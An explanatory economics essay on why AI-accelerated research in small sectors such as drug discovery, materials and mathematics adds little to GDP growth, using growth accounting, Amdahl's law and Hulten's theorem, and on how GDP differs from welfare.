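# How sector size limits the effect of AI-accelerated science on GDP growth, and what that means for welfare

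## How economic growth is measured and why sector size matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) can speed up research in some scientific fields far more than work in the rest of an economy. Economists can estimate how this uneven progress affects total output by using growth accounting, which traces a country's growth to its sources. The basic result is that a large improvement in a small industry raises total output only a little.

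Drug discovery is a useful example. Americans spent $467.0 billion on retail prescription drugs in 2024, according to *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights*, published by the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid (CMS). That was 9 per cent of health spending, which was itself 18.0 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output. Retail medicines therefore amounted to about 1.6 per cent of GDP. If AI tools let laboratories find promising compounds many times faster, the volume of medicines people receive might, after trials and approvals, grow ten percentage points faster each year than it otherwise would. That would add about 0.16 percentage points to annual GDP growth, raising a rate of 2.5 per cent to a little under 2.7 per cent.

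The estimate is rough because it leaves out drugs that hospitals administer and counts all medicines as domestic output, although some are imported. But no plausible correction would raise it from 0.16 points to several points. Because of how statisticians calculate GDP, research in one industry could change radically while GDP growth hardly moved.

### From spending to real output

Macmillan's *Measuring the Value of Economic Activity*, a textbook chapter, defines GDP as the market value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. GDP includes only final goods and services to avoid double counting. For example, it includes a patient's purchase of a pill but not the drug maker's purchase of the ingredients, because the pill's price already covers their cost.

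Nominal GDP adds up these sales at current prices, so it can rise because a country produces more or because prices go up. Real GDP removes the price changes, and "economic growth" normally means growth in real GDP. Growth in drug spending can be split in the same way. Spending rose 7.9 per cent in 2024, and CMS estimates that drug prices rose 1.4 per cent. The remaining increase of about 6.4 per cent came from people using more medicines, or different ones.

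The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, calculates most real output figures by dividing spending on a product by a price index, rather than by counting physical units (*Estimating Methods*, 2023). The index tracks the price of the same item over time and equals 100 in a reference year. If spending is $14 and the index is 112, real output is $14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50. The accuracy of this figure depends on the index. When a product improves and its price also changes, the index should capture only the price change, but BEA concedes that no method of separating the two works perfectly in every situation.

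Different products are also hard to combine. Adding 10 tonnes of coal to 20 tonnes of sugar makes no economic sense, to use an example from the United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the international standard for national accounts. Prices provide the common scale that quantities need, but prices also change.

BEA works through a case with two goods. In year 1 people buy 10 apples at $0.20 and 30 oranges at $0.10, for a total of $5.00. In year 2 they buy 20 apples at $0.25 and 20 oranges at $0.20, for a total of $9.00. Spending has risen 80 per cent, but how much more fruit is there? At year 1 prices, the second basket is worth $6.00 against $5.00 for the first, which makes growth 20 per cent. At year 2 prices, the first basket would have cost $8.50 against $9.00 for the second, and growth is only 6 per cent. Neither year's prices have the better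 claim, so BEA multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root:

√(1.200 × 1.059) = 1.127, or growth of 12.7 per cent.

Economists call this a Fisher index, after Irving Fisher. BEA calculates the index for each pair of consecutive years and multiplies the results to form a series. BEA adopted this method, called chain-weighting, in 1996.

A close approximation makes the role of sector size easier to see. Chain-weighted growth is, very nearly, an average of the growth rates of all the separate goods, in which each good's weight is its share of total spending:

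growth of real GDP ≈ s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

Here g is the growth in the quantity of a good and s is its share of spending, averaged over the two years. For changes as large as those in the fruit example, the formula needs logarithms instead of percentages. The apples' share of spending rose from 40 to about 56 per cent, an average of 47.8, and their quantity doubled. The oranges' share averaged 52.2 per cent, and their quantity fell by a third. The sum is 0.478 × ln 2 + 0.522 × ln(2/3) = 0.119, which converts back to growth of 12.7 per cent, the same as the Fisher index to one decimal place. For an industry that also sells to other firms, the weight is instead its total sales divided by GDP, but the same reasoning applies.

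### When a price collapses

Because the shares change every year, a good's weight can shrink even as its quantity rises quickly. Suppose people initially spend $10 of every $100 on a medical test and $90 on everything else. Each year, the number of tests doubles and their price falls by 60 per cent, while the quantity of everything else grows by 2 per cent at steady prices.

| Year | Tests' share of spending | Real growth, chain-weighted | Real growth at year 0 prices |
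|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.9% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 7.6% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 46.7% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 4.8% | 62.9% |

Although the tests improve at a constant rate, chain-weighted growth falls from 8.9 to 4.8 per cent and continues to fall towards 2 per cent. With fixed prices, growth rises instead, because the index values the tests at their original price. By year 5, it counts tests that people buy for $3.28 as $320 of output.

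Using old prices can greatly overstate economic growth. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US growth in 1998 using prices from several different years. The economy grew 4.5 per cent at 1995 prices, 18.8 per cent at 1980 prices and 37.4 per cent at 1970 prices, mostly because older prices give more weight to computers, which were once extremely expensive. Chain-weighting removes this problem. Whelan also found that computer output grew by 60 per cent a year between 1996 and 1998 and added 0.6 percentage points a year to GDP growth, which implies that computers had a weight of about 1 per cent in GDP.

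The case for using current prices, which give the lower figure, is that they reflect what one more unit is worth to a buyer. When a test costs $100, people buy it only where it is worth at least $100 to them. At $1, they also buy it for uses worth little more than $1, so the extra tests deserve a smaller weight. But this weighting leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what a buyer would have paid and the price. A patient who would have paid $100 for the test now keeps $99, and that gain matters a good deal for welfare.

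A product's weight can rise even as its price falls, if the quantity bought grows enough. In the example, spending on tests shrinks because the quantity doubles while the price falls by 60 per cent. If the price had fallen by only 40 per cent, spending would have risen by a fifth, and the tests' weight would have grown each year.

Whether relative spending on a good rises or falls when it becomes relatively cheaper depends on how readily buyers shift towards it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of one good halves relative to another. With an elasticity of 0.5, relative purchases of the cheaper good rise by 41 per cent and relative spending on it falls by 29 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, purchases double and spending does not change. With an elasticity of 2, purchases quadruple and spending doubles. Goods with an elasticity below 1 are complements,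 like car bodies and tyres. People want them together, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Goods with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, like two brands of painkiller.

The *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, shows that when some industries improve faster than others, the effect on total growth depends on how their products are related. If the products are complements, spending moves away from the fast-improving industries and total growth slows, which is known as the Baumol effect, whereas if they are substitutes, spending moves towards those industries and total growth rises. Both patterns occur in practice. Information-processing equipment became vastly cheaper between 1970 and 1998, but Whelan reports that its share of actual US spending on business equipment rose from 22 to 34 per cent.

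### Productivity

Output can grow without any advance in knowledge if people work more hours or install more machines. Economists use productivity statistics to try to separate these sources of growth from improvements in how work is done. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It rises when methods improve, but also when workers have more equipment. *AI is not a silver bullet* (Coyle, 2024) gives the example of a construction worker who swaps a spade for a mechanical digger. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. The digger counts as an input, so TFP rises only if output grows by more than the added inputs account for.

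US figures for 2025 show how labour productivity and TFP are related. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), output of private businesses outside farming grew 2.6 per cent and hours worked grew 0.4 per cent, so labour productivity rose 2.2 per cent. Capital and labour together grew 1.7 per cent, so TFP rose 0.8 per cent, after rounding. The rest of the increase in labour productivity came from additional capital per hour (0.9 percentage points) and changes in the make-up of the workforce (0.4 percentage points).

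Statisticians calculate TFP as a residual rather than observing it directly, so any error in measuring output or inputs ends up in it. It is still the best place to look for the effect of better science, because a discovery that lets the same people and machines produce more at first raises TFP and nothing else. TFP has grown slowly, by an average of 0.6 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0 per cent from 2019 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A few tenths of a percentage point from one new technology would therefore be a considerable addition, even if it barely showed in the headline GDP figures.

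### A higher level or a faster rate

A discovery can raise output once, which economists call a level effect, or it can raise the rate at which output grows from then on, which they call a growth effect.

Suppose AI-assisted research gradually raises output over ten years, until it is 3 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth is then about 0.3 percentage points faster in each of those years, since 1.003 to the power of ten is roughly 1.03. An economy that had been growing at 2 per cent a year grows at about 2.3 per cent for the decade and then at 2 per cent again. Its output remains 3 per cent higher than it would have been, but the growth rate after the decade no longer reflects the gain.

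If the extra 0.3 points of annual growth instead continue indefinitely, output is still 3 per cent higher after ten years, but it is about 12 per cent higher after 40 years and about a third higher after a century. The two cases produce identical statistics during the first decade, which is one reason why early data on a new technology are a poor guide to its long-run effect.

Small differences in growth compound if they last. Coyle discusses a forecast by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that, without a change in trend, world growth would fall a percentage point below its earlier rate of 2.8 per cent by the end of the decade. Average incomes would then double about every 40 years instead of every 25.

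The effect of a one-time rise in the level of GDP on the growth rate also depends on how quickly it arrives. Spread over thirty years, the same 3 per cent adds only 0.1 percentage points a year. If it all came within one year, growth would rise by 3 points and fall back the year after. Quarterly figures can show a larger jump because US statisticians express them at annual rates. Under the BEA's formula, a 5 per cent rise in one quarter becomes a growth rate of 21.6 per cent. A high growth rate for a quarter, or even a year, can therefore reflect a gain that happens only once.

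### Three separate claims

Discussions of AI and economic growth often conflate three claims: that growth will stay low, that output will stay low, and that people will be little better off. Each needs different evidence, and any one of them may be true when another is false.

Output can become large even when annual growth is low. An economy that grows at 2 per cent a year produces seven times as much after a century. A technology that raised output by half over fifty years would add only about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. A claim that output will stay low needs a baseline, since output could be far above today's level and still close to the path it would have followed without AI.

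National accountants routinely advise that GDP "cannot and should not be considered a direct measure of well-being", in the words of the United Nations standard. A separate United Nations chapter, *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, lists some of what GDP leaves out, such as unpaid household work and the benefits people get from the natural environment. It also recommends looking at how income and consumption are spread across groups, which no national total can show.

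Medical advances can improve welfare without a matching rise in GDP. If a cheap one-dose cure replaces lifelong treatment with expensive drugs, spending on the illness falls. The effect on real GDP depends on whether the price index treats the cure as a cheaper version of the old treatment or as a new product, but patients are healthier either way. GDP can also rise without a matching gain in welfare, as when people produce more by working longer hours and have less time for anything else.

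Several proposed definitions of transformative AI require economic growth to exceed a stated rate. If an economy stayed below that rate year after year, that would directly test only the claim about growth.

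## From faster discovery to higher productivity in a sector

The results from a research tool must pass through several more steps before they raise a sector's output. After a laboratory finds a candidate medicine, researchers test it in animals and then in people, a regulator approves it, a factory makes it and doctors prescribe it. AI can make the discovery step many times faster and leave the rest almost as slow as before.

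### The effect of speeding up one stage

Suppose a process takes one unit of time, and a fraction f of that time goes on the stage that AI accelerates. If the stage becomes k times as fast, it takes f/k. The other stages still take 1 − f, so the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

If AI speeds up half the work tenfold (f = 0.5, k = 10), the whole process becomes 1.82 times as fast. Raising k to 100 increases this only to 1.98, and the figure stays below 2 however large k is, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Applying AI to more of the work helps far more. If it speeds up 80 per cent of the work tenfold, the whole process becomes 3.57 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that a program's sequential steps limit how much extra processors can speed it up.

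The formula works for costs as well as for time. It assumes that the stages happen one after another and that the faster stage still produces results of the same quality. The second assumption matters a great deal for drugs.

### A worked example for drugs

*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimates how long each stage of drug development takes, what it costs and how often candidates pass it. The costs include spending on all the failed candidates behind each successful drug, but not the cost of tying up money for years. Prices have risen since 2010, but the formula uses only each stage's share of the total cost.

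| Stage | Years | Cost per approved drug ($ million) | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a first active compound | 1.0 | 24 | 80% |
| Turning it into a promising series | 1.5 | 49 | 75% |
| Refining the best compound | 2.0 | 146 | 85% |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1.0 | 62 | 69% |
| Phase I trials (mainly safety) | 1.5 | 128 | 54% |
| Phase II trials (first real test of benefit) | 2.5 | 185 | 34% |
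| Phase III trials (large-scale confirmation) | 2.5 | 235 | 70% |
| Submission to launch | 1.5 | 44 | 91% |
| Total | 13.5 | 873 | 4% |

The first three stages, which make up drug discovery in the narrow sense, take 4.5 of the 13.5 years, so f is one third for time. They account for $219 million of the $873 million, so f is about one quarter for cost. The next table shows what happens if AI makes these stages ten times faster and cheaper, or removes them altogether. It also shows what happens if AI instead picks better candidates, so that twice as many of them pass phase II.

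| Change | Years to launch | Cost per approved drug ($ million) | Approved drugs per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 873 | 1.00 |
| Discovery ten times faster and cheaper | 9.5 | 676 | 1.29 |
| Discovery instant and free | 9.0 | 654 | 1.33 |
| Phase II success rate doubled | 13.5 | 576 | 1.52 |
| Discovery ten times faster and cheaper, and phase II success doubled | 9.5 | 477 | 1.83 |

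Doubling the phase II success rate raises output per dollar more than making discovery free. The cost of each approved drug includes the cost of the candidates that failed, and doubling the success rate halves the number of candidates companies need per approval in phase II and every earlier stage. Most of the $873 million is spent in those stages.

Cutting four years from development brings each medicine to patients four years sooner, which benefits them. But the number of drugs launched each year rises permanently only if companies start more projects or fewer projects fail. Otherwise, launches rise temporarily as drugs arrive early, then return to the old rate, much like the one-time rise in the level of GDP described earlier.

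Some forecasts for AI in medicine therefore depend on changes outside the laboratory. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that designing one drug takes ten years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. On the figures above, a new medicine would still take nine years even if discovery became that fast. Reducing the whole process to months would require replacing most trials in people or finding a way to observe a drug's long-term effects without waiting for them.

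### Drug candidates and their trial results

AI has accelerated the early stages of drug development. According to Curto Millet (2025), in *Will AI-Powered Scientific Discovery Catalyze Economic Growth?*, working out the shape of a single protein, which helps chemists design drugs that act on it, could once take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system has predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins from their chemical sequences. Chemists looking for a small-molecule drug also have more than 10⁶⁰ possible compounds to choose from, so AI that can rank compounds before anyone makes them saves a great deal of work.

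General-purpose models can now do some of this specialist work too. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes asking its Claude models to design proteins that attach to 15 chosen targets, a task that has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. The models succeeded for 14 of the 15. Between 22 and 35 per cent of the individual designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in a typical design campaign.

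A molecule that binds to its target in a test tube can still be toxic, fail to reach the right tissue or act on a protein that does not drive the disease. Companies find this out in human trials, where there is less evidence on how AI-discovered drugs perform. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase I, well above the usual rate. In phase II the figure was about 40 per cent, close to the historical average, though very few molecules had reached that phase. This pattern would make sense if AI had become good at designing safe, drug-like molecules but not yet much better at choosing which biological target to act on.

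Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs, produced one of the more encouraging results. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. In a 12-week phase II trial with 71 patients, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The trial was too small and short to establish that the drug works, but it showed that a largely AI-derived candidate could reach patients and show promise. One drug is not enough to determine whether success rates have changed.

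### Materials

Materials research has a similar gap between prediction and use. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues (2023) used Google DeepMind's GNoME system to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures and classed about 381,000 of them as the most stable. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted structures independently. A material is worth trying to produce if calculations suggest it is stable, but those calculations do not show how to make it and give little indication of whether it would be useful.

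Robots can take over some of the work of making materials, though in one case the weak step was identifying what they had made. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory in California had produced 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the results and argued that none of the compounds was new, partly because the automated analysis had mistaken disordered versions of known materials for new ones.

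Automation also works for only some experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds AI research systems, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories can mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. These laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Even a successful synthesis produces only a few grams of powder. Before a new battery material can raise output, engineers have to make it by the tonne at an acceptable price, show that it survives years of use and redesign products around it.

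### Mathematics and software

Mathematics has none of these physical steps, and progress there has been unusually fast. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the best single year had four. The solved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the company's Claude models.

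The work has also become cheap. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, about 63 per cent of them full solutions and another 27 per cent solutions of special cases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so even at $1,000 per attempt, the computing would have cost about $4 million in total.

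How easily results can be checked explains much of the difference between mathematics and medicine. A computer can test a proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist who wants to confirm what a protein does has to make it and try it in a living system. In the formula, f is close to 1 for mathematics. But Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would eventually find some. If they do, the gains will appear in other sectors' output, because mathematics itself sells almost nothing.

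Even among tasks that computers can check, the acceleration is uneven. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 comparison of the pace of public discoveries across several fields, found a sharp rise in reports of security flaws. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much internet traffic, had disclosed 39 flaws by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. But the speed of standard algorithms, such as those that solve scheduling problems or play chess, was improving no faster than before. This may be because AI companies have paid for a great deal of flaw-hunting, or because they keep their best algorithms secret, in which case public records would understate progress.

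### Bottlenecks within research

The same reasoning applies inside the research stage, because a research project is a chain of tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the Northwestern economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it can perform as well as on how productive it is at them, and that the tasks it cannot perform become bottlenecks. Making AI better at what it already does then yields less and less. Further gains have to come from extending it to tasks that people still do, such as running an experiment or recruiting patients.

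AI could relieve a bottleneck that Jones identified in 2009, when he observed that researchers were finding it harder to learn enough to add to what was already known. As Curto Millet recounts, doctorates were taking longer, Nobel laureates were making their breakthroughs later in life, and scientists were specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. An AI system trained on most of the literature could shorten researchers' preparation and help them combine ideas from distant fields.

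Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) estimates the size of the bottlenecks in different fields. The company classified about 207,000 research sessions with Claude, surveyed 528 researchers and built an economic model of research with a fixed budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) reports that, in this model, output would rise 15 to 16 times in computing, mathematics and statistics if AI did every non-physical step. It would rise only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes up about 40 per cent of researchers' time. If today's AI were widely adopted, the model's estimated gains would be 2.02 times in statistics, 1.96 times in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry.

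These figures are calculated from assumptions, and Anthropic sells the tool in question, but the fields rank in the order the formula predicts. With 40 per cent of the work untouched, the simple formula allows at most a 2.5-fold gain. Anthropic's figure for laboratory sciences is higher, probably because its model lets researchers replace some physical work with digital work, for instance by simulating more and testing less. How far they can do that in practice is one of the main uncertainties about AI in science.

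Agrawal and colleagues are more optimistic about improvements to a single stage. They divide research into generating questions, ideas and designs and then testing them, and write overall productivity as the product of four terms, one for each stage:

ω = α × β × γ × δ.

In this equation, doubling any one term doubles the total, without the ceiling that Amdahl's law imposes. Amdahl's law describes saving time in one stage, which leaves the time spent in the others unchanged, so further speedups soon add little. This equation describes improving what a stage passes on, which makes the later stages more productive as well, as the phase II example showed. If AI proposes molecules that are twice as likely to work, the same number of expensive trials yields twice as many working drugs on average. But a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that experiments and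 clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time.

### Hours saved and untested ideas

Scientists' own reports suggest that AI has so far increased the supply of ideas more than the capacity to test them. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Saving seven hours lets someone who works 45 hours a week do about 18 per cent more work in the same time.

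Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its output. Codreanu told Hall that 89 per cent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on verification, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection.

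A growing backlog is expected when an early stage speeds up and a later one does not. It can still be useful, because a laboratory with 50 hypotheses and time to test five can choose the best five, if it can identify them. The survey has clear weaknesses. It relied on online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Codreanu and colleagues also did not measure how many discoveries the extra hours produced.

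Usage data are consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. These tasks take up a good part of a scientist's week, but they rarely delay a new medicine or material.

### From new products to a sector's output

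Suppose AI raises the number of new medicines by 29 per cent, as in the example of discovery becoming ten times faster and cheaper. The pharmaceutical industry's output would rise by much less, because most of the medicines people take in any year have been on the market for a long time. If new medicines normally add 3 per cent a year to the industry's real output, then 29 per cent more of them, equally useful on average, would add about 3.9 per cent, so the industry would grow 0.9 percentage points faster. For drug volumes to grow ten percentage points faster, as in the calculation that opened the discussion of GDP, the contribution of new medicines would have to more than quadruple.

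Companies might instead keep the savings and launch the same number of drugs. If an industry spends a fifth of its sales revenue on research, a 23 per cent cut in the cost of each new drug frees resources worth about 4.5 per cent of sales, which is a one-time productivity gain.

Manufacturing and adoption add further delays. A factory that makes tablets cannot switch to growing cells for a gene therapy, so the therapy needs a new plant, which a regulator has to inspect. Insurers decide whether to pay for the treatment, doctors wait for evidence, and patients may live far from a clinic that offers it. Even a large improvement in research can therefore take a decade or more to raise an industry's output.

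### How large the sectors are

The effect on the whole economy also depends on the size of the industry, which official figures measure mainly by sales or by value added. Sales, or spending, count everything customers pay. Value added subtracts what an industry buys from other firms, so a company selling $100 of pills made with $40 of purchased ingredients and services has value added of $60. Value added across all industries sums to GDP, while sales sum to much more.

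The figures below are for the United States. The health figures come from CMS, the manufacturing and digital economy figures from the BEA, and the research and development (R&D) figure from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a federal agency that surveys research spending.

| Sector | Year | Measure | Amount | Relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail prescription drugs | 2024 | Spending | $467 billion | 1.6% |
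| All health care | 2024 | Spending | $5.3 trillion | 18.0% |
| All manufacturing, including chemicals and materials | 2023 | Value added | about $2.8 trillion | about 10% |
| Digital economy, including software | 2022 | Value added | $2.6 trillion | 10.0% |
| R&D in all sectors | 2023 (estimate) | Spending | about $940 billion | about 3.4% |

The rows overlap, so adding them up does not give a meaningful total. Health care includes drugs, and much of the R&D happens in the other sectors. The rows for manufacturing and the digital economy are upper limits, since they also cover cars, food, telephone networks and online shopping. Chemicals and software alone are much smaller.

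Health care spending is more than ten times as large as retail drug spending, but most of it pays for hospitals, doctors and nursing, and a better way of finding molecules does not make those more productive. A tool that only sped up drug discovery would affect the 1.6 per cent of GDP spent on retail drugs. If it also helped nurses and surgeons do more in a day, it would affect a much larger part of the 18 per cent spent on health care.

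Sales can also be tiny where scientific progress is greatest. Mathematics has no row in the table because nobody sells theorems, and it enters GDP mainly through the salaries of the people who work in it. Similarly, scientists pay nothing for the 200 million protein structures that AlphaFold predicted. At $100,000 each, the low end of what laboratories used to spend on one, the structures would cost $20 trillion, or about two-thirds of US GDP, but nobody would have bought that many at that price.

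## How a sector's sales determine its effect on GDP

When a sector becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by the percentage gain multiplied by the sector's sales as a share of GDP. Economists call this rule Hulten's theorem, after the American economist Charles Hulten. It also applies to losses, so if oil sales equal 2 per cent of GDP and oil producers get 1 per cent less from the same workers and equipment, total output falls by 0.02 per cent.

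With several sectors, the effects add up:

change in ln Y = D₁ × change in ln A₁ + D₂ × change in ln A₂ + …

Here Y is total output, A is a sector's productivity and D is its sales divided by GDP. Small changes in the logarithms are almost the same as percentage changes. The weights are called Domar weights because Evsey Domar proposed them in 1961. Hulten (1978) proved in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* that the sum equals the rate at which an economy's productive capacity grows while its labour and capital stay the same.

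Under perfect competition, once a sector's sales are known, the effect of a small change on GDP does not depend on how easily buyers can find substitutes, how complex the supply chains are or how quickly workers and capital can move. This is surprising because, as Baqaee (2025) points out in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, one would expect all three to matter.

### Why sales are enough

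Suppose GDP is $1,000 and one sector has sales of $20, or 2 per cent of GDP. If its productivity rises by 10 per cent, the same workers, machines and materials produce goods worth $22 at the old prices.

The extra goods are worth about $2 to whoever receives them. A price reflects what one more unit is worth to a buyer, so a household that gets another $2 of the good is about $2 better off. Firms buy materials until the last dollar's worth adds only a dollar to their output. The value of the extra goods is therefore the same whether they go straight to households or pass through ten factories first.

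The economy will also adjust. The sector may need fewer workers, its customers may redesign their products, and other industries may hire the people it lets go. For a small change, these adjustments add almost nothing to total output, because workers and machines were already in their most valuable uses. If the last worker in a bakery and the last worker in a garage each add $200 a day, moving the bakery worker to the garage leaves total output the same. The total gain is therefore still about the original $2, or 0.2 per cent of $1,000.

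Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, set out the general version. Imagine a planner who allocates all labour and materials to make Y, the value of final consumption, as large as possible. Under perfect competition, markets reach the same allocation, which economists call the first welfare theorem. Sector i produces yᵢ = AᵢFᵢ, where Fᵢ depends on its inputs and Aᵢ is its productivity. One more unit of its product raises Y by the product's price, pᵢ. Because the planner has already chosen the best allocation, small changes to it can be ignored (this is the envelope theorem), and

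dY/dAᵢ = pᵢFᵢ = pᵢyᵢ/Aᵢ.

Multiplying both sides by Aᵢ/Y makes the changes proportional:

d ln Y / d ln Aᵢ = pᵢyᵢ / Y.

The right-hand side is the sector's sales divided by GDP.

A large gain can be treated as a series of small ones. If the sector's productivity doubles while its sales stay at 2 per cent of GDP, output rises by 0.02 × ln 2, or about 1.4 per cent. Multiplying 2 per cent by 100 per cent gives 2 per cent, which is too high because each further unit of the product is worth less than the one before. Spread over ten years, the doubling adds about 0.14 percentage points to annual growth. To add a full percentage point a year for ten years, the sector would need its productivity to rise about 145-fold while its share of GDP held steady, which is unlikely for a product that becomes so cheap.

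### Why the weights add up to more than one

A Domar weight includes a sector's sales to other firms, even though GDP counts only final goods. In an economy whose only final good is pills, suppose a chemical company sells $40 of ingredients to a drug maker, which sells $100 of pills to patients. GDP is $100, and the weights are 0.4 for the chemical company and 1.0 for the drug maker, or 1.4 in total.

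If both companies become 1 per cent more productive, output rises by 1.4 per cent. The drug maker gets 1 per cent more pills from the same inputs. It also receives 1 per cent more ingredients, which make up 40 per cent of its costs, and this adds another 0.4 per cent. Weights based on value added, 0.4 and 0.6, would give a total of only 1 per cent. Hulten explains that making materials more efficiently also raises the output of the firms that use them, so weights based on sales add up to more than one wherever firms buy from each other.

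Syrquin (1987), in *Growth accounting with intermediate inputs and the transmission of technical change*, argued that this magnification is more illusory than real, because it depends on how economists define a sector's productivity. The drug maker's extra 1 per cent of pills is worth $1, which is 1.67 per cent of its $60 of value added. Multiplying 1.67 by the value-added weight of 0.6 gives 1 per cent, the same as before. Either weight works if it is paired with the matching measure of productivity. Multiplying a gain in total output by a share of value added understates the effect of any industry that buys a lot from others.

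### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is exact only for very small changes, because sales shares move when productivity does. Baqaee notes that oil sales rose from 2 per cent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 per cent in 1980, after a series of cuts in supply. A further cut of the same size would therefore have reduced world GDP by about four times as much in 1980 as in 1972. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61 per cent, whereas the theorem gives 0.23 per cent. They also compare electricity with the retailer Walmart, each with sales of about 4 per cent of US GDP. A small disruption to either would reduce GDP by about the same amount, but losing most of the electricity supply would be far worse than losing most of Walmart. Large improvements in productivity also change sales shares, often reducing them.

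The market for patented medicines is far from perfectly competitive. Suppose a pill costs $10 to make and sells for $100, and the factory becomes 10 per cent more productive. If it uses the same inputs to make 110 pills instead of 100, the extra ten are worth $1,000 to buyers, or 10 per cent of the original sales. If it makes the same 100 pills with fewer inputs, it saves only $91, or 0.9 per cent of sales. At a competitive price of $10, the two percentages would be nearly equal. When prices are well above costs, the effect on output therefore depends on whether the gain is used to raise production or save inputs, as well as on the sector's share of sales. The high price also pays for research, which costs the same whether a thousand people take the pill or a million. This fixed cost conflicts with the assumption in Hulten's proof that doubling all of a sector's inputs exactly doubles its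 output.

Workers and materials also have to be able to move, which takes time. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, consider a 5 per cent fall in productivity in the $500 billion market for integrated circuits. In the long run the loss is about $25 billion, as Hulten's theorem implies. At first, though, manufacturers cannot find other suppliers, and a 5 per cent shortage of chips stops production of 5 per cent of the $5 trillion of goods that contain them, a loss of $250 billion. The initial benefit of an improvement, by contrast, may be smaller than the long-run benefit, because a car maker that is short of other inputs can make little use of a sudden abundance of cheap chips.

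The formula also treats each sector's productivity as given. If better research tools in the drug industry also help agricultural companies breed crops, the formula includes that benefit only if someone enters it as a separate productivity gain in agriculture.

Finally, benefits without a price, such as AlphaFold's free protein structures, have no weight, and neither do products that do not exist yet. A study of Belgian manufacturers, described by Baqaee, suggests that new products and suppliers can matter a great deal. Each 1 per cent of suppliers that a firm gained lowered its costs by about 0.3 per cent. Under perfect competition the effect would have been zero, because the last supplier to join would have been worth no more than its price. The gain and loss of suppliers could account for around half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018. If new medicines are similar,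 a calculation based on the sales of existing ones could leave out much of the benefit.

The theorem holds labour and capital fixed, so it gives the effect on TFP. The effect on GDP is usually larger, because higher productivity encourages investment. In an earlier study, Hulten found that technical progress accounted for 34 per cent of US growth between 1948 and 1966 by the usual measure, and for nearly 64 per cent once he included the extra capital it made possible.

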